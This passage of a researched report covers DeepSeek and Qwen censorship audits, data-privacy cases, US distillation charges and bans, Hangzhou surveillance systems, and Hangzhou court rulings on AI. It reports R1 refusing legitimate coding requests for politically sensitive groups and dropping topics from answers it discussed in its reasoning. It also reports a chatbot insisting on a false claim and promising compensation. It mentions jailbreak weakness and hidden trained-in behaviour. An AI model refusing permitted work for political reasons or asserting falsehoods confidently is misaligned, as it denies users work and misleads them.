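Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested the result on R1, which shows users its reasoning before its answer. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had suppressed, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. The service blocked only 12, four with an error message and eight with a blank reply. In another 72 cases, R1 discussed the topic in its reasoning but used none of the topic's keywords in its final answer. Censorship was most common for legal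 institutions, politics and historical events. The researchers found none when they asked about 20 control topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as global warming.

A keyword count is a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a subject without using the keywords. But this is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the same count found nothing unusual in the control topics. The audit's claim that R1 also repeats propaganda is weaker, because it rests partly on R1's frequent use of words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in both the *People's Daily* and company brochures.

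The error messages must come from DeepSeek's service, because model weights cannot return one. In January 2025, users also saw DeepSeek's app delete half-finished answers. Qiu and colleagues sent every question through DeepSeek's servers, so they could not tell where the 72 evasive answers came from.

Other evidence indicates that much of the avoidance is in the weights. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge, so it does not add a separate filter that can be removed. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported tests of the full R1 run from its published weights, with no outside service to intervene. R1 refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, often after planning the code in its reasoning. Retraining can undo some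 of this avoidance. In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics.

Less data is available on Qwen. CAISI's Kimi study, which included Qwen3-Next-80B, measured how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and was the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested, so Qwen was less censored by that measure. Kimi scored about the same as R1-0528 in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a model's score in one language does not reliably predict its score in another. Qiu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found much more censorship in small Qwen models that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's output. It is unclear how much of that censorship came from Alibaba's training and how much from DeepSeek's.

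### Privacy cases and device bans

Governments acted on DeepSeek's app before they had much evidence about its models. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

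DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025. In April, the country's privacy commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate in China without their consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed at the end of April.

Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to make its data transfers to China lawful, end them or withdraw the app. DeepSeek did none of these, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it from their app stores.

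Bans on government devices came quickly and needed less proof. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In the United States, governors or their agencies led the restrictions in Texas, New York and Virginia, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025), signed on 11 February, gave state employees until the next day to delete DeepSeek's apps. Its grounds included possible Chinese government access to user data, unencrypted transmission and weak resistance to jailbreaks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive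 order banning use of Deepseek*.

### The distillation charges

In 2026 the dispute turned to how Chinese companies had trained their models. Distillation means training one model on another's output, usually a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. It is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distilling their models to build competing systems.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect answers. The law and policy site Just Security reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges, under 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. That is still a useful amount of training data, since DeepSeek's engineers began tuning R1 with only several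 thousand worked solutions. The White House followed in April with a similar charge against China in general, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In a joint advisory on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, extracted billions of tokens, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The agencies accuse Alibaba of using Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' software engineering and customer-service dialogue. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

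The advisory lists 12 US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the models' release dates conflict with this claim. At least eight came out after R1's release in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not appear until August and September. The original R1 and V3 could not have used these later models, though DeepSeek kept the same names for updated versions, which could have used some of them. In material published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

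Some of the evidence on Alibaba is public. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. This confirms that Alibaba used the technique, but not that it did so on the scale the agencies allege.

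China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson defended distillation as a neutral technique, said that some US firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had been more open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had promised nothing concrete, according to a US official interviewed by Reuters.

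It is less clear how much distillation contributed. The same US official said Washington considered it the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. DeepSeek's published methods, which other laboratories have studied and reused, support their view at least in part.

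### The US federal order

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July and appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October 2026. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates the homeland security secretary's letter to 26 June. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, for example where removal would disrupt a critical function. If counted from 24 July, that period ended four weeks before the public notice.

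The order does not bind private companies or individuals, and it exempts national security systems, which a December 2025 law had already addressed. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security.

Most of the department's reasons concern data. DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the state has broad powers to demand access, and its hosted service collects personal information and may track users' devices. Officials could also reveal sensitive information in their prompts. The order adds that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. It does not cite the distillation advisory, which came out more than six weeks after the order's date.

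### What running a local copy changes

An organisation that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers sends no prompts to DeepSeek. This removes the basis of the Italian, South Korean and German cases and most of the reasons given in the federal order. A US cloud company that hosts the model can do much the same for its customers.

A local copy of the model mostly behaves the same. It doesn't have the service's error messages and deleted answers, but it keeps whatever evasiveness was trained into the weights. It also keeps R1-0528's weakness against jailbreaks and hijacking, and it loses the risk-control system DeepSeek runs on its own service. The operator can add a guard model or retrain the weights. Ordinary malware is a smaller worry, because weight files in the usual modern format hold only numbers, and engineers can inspect the code that comes with them. They would find it much harder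 to detect a harmful behaviour deliberately trained into the model.

Running DeepSeek's models locally does not settle the industrial dispute, because if DeepSeek did train on American models' answers, every copy includes what the models gained from that training, wherever it runs.

These differences affect what a ban should cover. Virginia's order covers applications that DeepSeek developed, so it seems to allow another company's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. The federal order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's models. Concern about data flowing to China cannot justify banning those products when they run entirely in the United States, so the case for banning them depends on how the models behave.

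## Surveillance systems and court rulings in Hangzhou

Hangzhou's residents can choose not to use DeepSeek's chatbot, but they have had much less choice about the systems that time their traffic lights or that controlled who could board a train during the pandemic.

### City Brain

Alibaba and the city government launched City Brain in October 2016 to ease traffic jams. Xinmei Shen, writing for a unit of the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, reported that it runs on data from the traffic police and other authorities. Software picks out vehicles in video from junction cameras and estimates the queue on each road, while GPS readings from cars and buses show how fast traffic is moving. City Brain can give a longer green light to a road where a queue is growing, and time the next lights so that the released cars don't have to stop again. By January 2019 it coordinated more than 1,000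 signals, according to CNN (2019). It also detects accidents on video, which helps the police respond faster, and can turn lights green ahead of an ambulance.

*Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (Li, 2018) describes a test of the ambulance feature. On 9 October 2018 an ambulance travelled seven kilometres through 21 traffic lights in about 14 minutes instead of nearly 30, saving about 45 seconds per light. This was a single staged run, and the 30 minutes seems to have been the usual time for the route rather than a measurement from the same day.

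The evidence for the whole city is weaker. Alibaba's best-known claim is that Hangzhou fell from 5th to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities. Simon Hu, then president of Alibaba Cloud, credited City Brain, according to *Alibaba Cloud Launched 'ET City Brain 2.0' in Hangzhou*, a report on Alibaba's news site, Alizila. But a city can drop in the ranking because traffic elsewhere gets worse, and Hangzhou was also opening metro lines and restricting car use in those years. The ranking probably came from AutoNavi, a mapping company that Alibaba owns.

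Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* gives a more specific figure, a 15.3% rise in average speeds on roads with 128 controlled junctions. That would shorten a journey by about 13%, but a Hangzhou police official told the same outlet that travel time had halved. Both can be true only if the official meant a particular route. A fair test would compare the 128 junctions with similar ones that kept their old timings.

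The Week's *How Alibaba's City Brain is solving traffic congestion* reported warnings from privacy campaigners that the system could also be used for surveillance. Their concern is reasonable, since cameras that track traffic between junctions can also track a single car.

### The health code

On 11 February 2020, Hangzhou launched a health code in Alipay, the payment app run by an Alibaba affiliate. Residents entered their identity number, travel history, symptoms and contacts with infected people, and the software combined their answers with official records. A green code let the holder move freely. Yellow meant up to seven days of quarantine, and red meant 14. People with yellow or red codes had to report their health every day until the code turned green.

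The city explained these categories but not the full rules behind them, and TechNode (2020) noted that residents learned little about what determined the colours that governed their daily lives. In March 2020 a *New York Times* investigation found that the software appeared to share users' locations with the police. Even rare errors could affect many people. Zhejiang officials said in late February that 50 million people had signed up and 98.2% had green codes, which left about 900,000 with yellow or red.

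The health code spread across China within weeks, partly because Alipay and Tencent's WeChat were already on most phones. Pandaily's *Hangzhou Faces Backlash From Chinese Netizens Over Permanent Health Code Plan* reports that each city or province ran its own version. In the clearest abuse, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red in June 2022, after many of them had planned to protest over frozen deposits. The city punished five officials. China dropped most code checks in December 2022.

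On 22 May 2020, Sun Yongrong, the director of Hangzhou's health commission, proposed a permanent version of the city's health code that would score residents from 0 to 100 on their medical records and habits, CNN (2020) reported. In the mock-up, 15,000 steps added five points, five cigarettes subtracted three and 200 millilitres of strong liquor subtracted one and a half, according to the South China Morning Post. The design also ranked each user against the rest of the city, and TechNode reported that it would rank companies too.

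Thousands of people objected on the social network Weibo. One, quoted by NDTV, asked why the city wanted to build a "leader board" out of private health data. The timing was awkward because China was about to adopt a Civil Code with new protections for privacy and personal data. Officials had presented the score as a design idea, and Hangzhou did not go on to rank its residents. The ordinary code stayed in use for another two and a half years.

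### Hikvision and Dahua

The world's two largest makers of surveillance cameras, Hikvision and Dahua, are also based in Hangzhou. A state-owned electronics group controls Hikvision, while private entrepreneurs founded Dahua. Both sold equipment in Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims.

Much of the evidence about Hikvision's and Dahua's surveillance work comes from public tenders and the companies' marketing. In 2018 the journalist Charles Rollet reported in *Foreign Policy* that the two companies had won at least $1.2 billion of government contracts for 11 surveillance projects in Xinjiang. IPVM, a US trade publication on surveillance equipment, found that one Hikvision project included face-recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques. In November 2019, IPVM found a Hikvision web page advertising a camera that could identify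 Uyghurs, which the company removed after IPVM asked about it. In February 2021, IPVM and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Dahua documents described software to alert police when a camera detected a Uyghur.

Tender documents are strong evidence of what officials ordered and which companies agreed to supply it, but weaker evidence of how police used each camera or how well ethnic recognition worked. The sales material makes it hard to argue that the companies sold only general-purpose cameras.

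The US commerce department added both companies to its Entity List on 7 October 2019, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American components. It cited their role in the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. Most other restrictions rest on security grounds:

- In August 2018, Congress banned federal agencies from buying the companies' video equipment.
- In November 2022, the US communications regulator, the FCC, stopped approving their new equipment for public safety, government buildings and critical infrastructure. A US appeals court upheld the ban in 2024 but found the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure too broad.
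- Britain told its departments in November 2022 to stop installing such cameras at sensitive sites, and Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business in June 2025.
- In October 2025, the FCC voted for rules that let it restrict further sales of models it had already approved.
- An earlier US law set 30 June 2026 as the date from which the defence department may not contract directly with firms on its list of Chinese military companies. The January 2025 list included both Hikvision and Dahua.

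Hikvision opposed the 2019 listing and said it respected human rights. A review it commissioned from Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US war-crimes ambassador, concluded that the company had not knowingly set out to commit abuses through its Xinjiang contracts. Intent is a narrow test, given that the company's tender documents named mosques. In December 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Hikvision was leaving five of the contracts. Dahua denied that it had developed products to target an ethnic group.

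### The Safari Park case

One dispute over face recognition in Hangzhou reached the courts, but the defendant was a private zoo. In April 2019, Guo Bing, a law lecturer, bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park that used fingerprints for entry, and the park photographed him and his wife. That October, the park told pass holders to register their faces or lose entry, and Guo sued.

The Fuyang District People's Court ruled in November 2020 that the park had broken its contract by changing the entry method. It also found that the park did not need the photographs for a fingerprint system and could not keep them for face recognition. It awarded Guo 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data. In April 2021, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered the park to delete his fingerprints as well, since it no longer used fingerprint gates.

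Guo also asked the courts to declare the park's biometric entry rules invalid, and they refused. The ruling therefore protected one customer from a change of terms but did not stop zoos from using face recognition.

### The Hangzhou Internet Court

The Hangzhou Internet Court opened in August 2017 as China's first court for online disputes. Parties file documents, present evidence and usually argue their cases online, and they can appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court.

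An early AI case concerned Ada, a computer-generated character whose movements came from a human performer. A company had used videos of Ada in its advertising. In 2023 the court ruled that Ada could not own rights as an author or performer, but that the firm that created the character did own such rights. It awarded the firm 120,000 yuan.

#### The Ultraman models

A harder case concerned a platform where users trained and shared image models. According to CMS, a law firm, Shanghai Xinchuanghua, which held rights to the Japanese superhero Ultraman, sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology in February 2024. Users had uploaded Ultraman pictures to Shuimu's platform and trained LoRA models on them. A LoRA is a small add-on that changes a large model's behaviour without retraining all of it. For example, to change a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, it can store one table of 1,000 by 8 and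 another of 8 by 1,000, and add their product to the original. The two tables hold 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so users can easily share them. Anyone who applied the Ultraman add-on could reliably generate images of the character.

Xinchuanghua asked for 300,000 yuan. Shuimu replied that users had supplied the pictures and that it qualified for the "safe harbour", which protects platforms that remove infringing material after a complaint.

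On 25 September 2024 the court rejected that defence and awarded 30,000 yuan. It found that Shuimu had not infringed copyright directly, because users chose the training pictures and decided what to publish. A platform in that position has no general duty to check every upload. But Shuimu should have known about this infringement, for reasons set out in China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*. The company earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models. Ultraman is famous, and the infringing pictures appeared on the platform's own home page. The LoRA also made the output predictable, unlike ordinary image generation, so the company could foresee the harm. It blocked the material after it was sued, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

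Xinchuanghua appealed because the court had not also found unfair competition, and lost on 30 December 2024. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that the appeal judges counted the late clean-up in Shuimu's favour. The two courts were answering different questions, so the same late clean-up could show carelessness about copyright and still be evidence against a deliberate plan to compete unfairly.

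The courts decided the case on a platform's responsibility for what users published. They favoured leniency towards training, but CMS goes too far in calling this China's first judgment that training a generative model is fair use.

#### The chatbot's promise

In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it repeated that the campus was real and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot corrected its answer and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026) describe the ruling in detail in the *Zhejiang Legal Daily*.

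The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise for itself or act as its operator's agent. The company had neither used the chatbot to announce an offer nor agreed to be bound by its answers, and a user could not reasonably rely on such a random statement. Under this reasoning, the result could be different if a shop set up a chatbot to quote prices or approve refunds, because the shop would then be using it to express its own decisions.

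The court also had to decide whether to apply product liability, which does not require fault, or the Civil Code's ordinary fault rule. It chose the fault rule because a general chatbot is a service with no fixed purpose or workable quality test, and its provider cannot foresee every answer. It also argued, mainly on policy grounds, that strict liability could hold back the industry.

Liang lost on every part of the fault test. The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page and in the chat window, and had used retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before answering. He had no evidence that he had missed an application or lost money. The court announced the result on 29 December 2025, and neither side appealed. The court said that services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher standards, according to *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not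 Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (Seagull Song and Wang Mo, 2026).

#### Fake recommendations

In May 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court disclosed a ruling against two companies whose AI tool wrote posts in the style of a well-known social media platform, including reviews of products the user had never tried. The platform had sued, and the court ordered the companies to pay 100,000 yuan for unfair competition. The court treated the platform's body of authentic posts as an interest worth protecting, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026). Unlike a general chatbot, which can also write fake reviews, the tool was designed and advertised for that platform, which made the misuse easy to foresee.

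### When a provider must act

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* extended much of the Hangzhou court's approach to the whole country. Under Article 3, a claimant must generally prove fault unless a statute sets a different rule. The Opinions guide judges in applying existing law but do not create new law, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

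If a chatbot falsely tells users that a shopkeeper has a fraud conviction, the shopkeeper can send the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. If the provider does not promptly stop the false answer, it is liable for the resulting harm (Article 7). Stopping it is harder than deleting a post because the model writes a new answer each time. The provider could filter answers that mention the shopkeeper, but a crude filter would also block true ones.

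Providers must sometimes act before anyone complains. The Hangzhou court imposed a strict duty to screen out content the law bans outright. Providers also cannot ignore obvious infringement, as Shuimu did. The Opinions have no separate article on this, but Jiang Peishan (2026), in *Technology Is Not an "Exemption Card"*, reports that the Supreme People's Court would consider applying the Civil Code's existing rule for platforms that knew or should have known.

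For ordinary mistakes, reasonable care means clear warnings and the accuracy measures that are normal in the industry. The standard is higher for providers that have more control over the output or profit more from it. The weakness of this test is that the industry partly sets its own standard. If every chatbot makes the same kind of error, no provider is careless by comparison.

The notice rule also fits hosted services much better than open-weight models, because Alibaba can change its own chatbot but not a copy of Qwen on someone else's computer. The Opinions allow courts to excuse people who share free open-source code modules and disclose their functions and risks, according to *People's Court Daily* (2026). It is unclear whether model weights count as code modules.

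Other courts have assigned liability differently. In another Ultraman case, the Guangzhou Internet Court treated an AI platform as a direct infringer. In *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, a Shanghai court held a user liable for training and publishing a LoRA of a character called Medusa. The Supreme People's Court left open whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful. *Eight Years of Judicial Protection in the Cloud* (Wu Sunlin, 2026) reports that online copyright cases moved out of the internet courts in November 2025, so the Hangzhou Internet Court may have less influence on that question. It gained jurisdiction over disputes about data, personal information, virtual property and online unfair competition instead.

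These cases show how judges apply broad words such as "reasonable" to real facts, which a statute cannot do, but they are a small and selective sample. *Typical Copyright Cases of the Hangzhou Internet Court in 2023* (Zhang Chong, Lu Yichun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the court received 2,311 copyright cases that year and that its judges chose a few representative ones to publish. The court had not published the full chatbot judgment when Song and Wang wrote about it in February 2026. Chinese judges may follow such a ruling but are not bound by it, although Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* says it established a precedent.

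All the defendants in these cases were private businesses. None of the rulings covered City Brain, the health code or police use of Hikvision's cameras, and published judgments against government systems of this kind are rare. In Zhengzhou, the city's own authorities disciplined the officials who misused its health codes.
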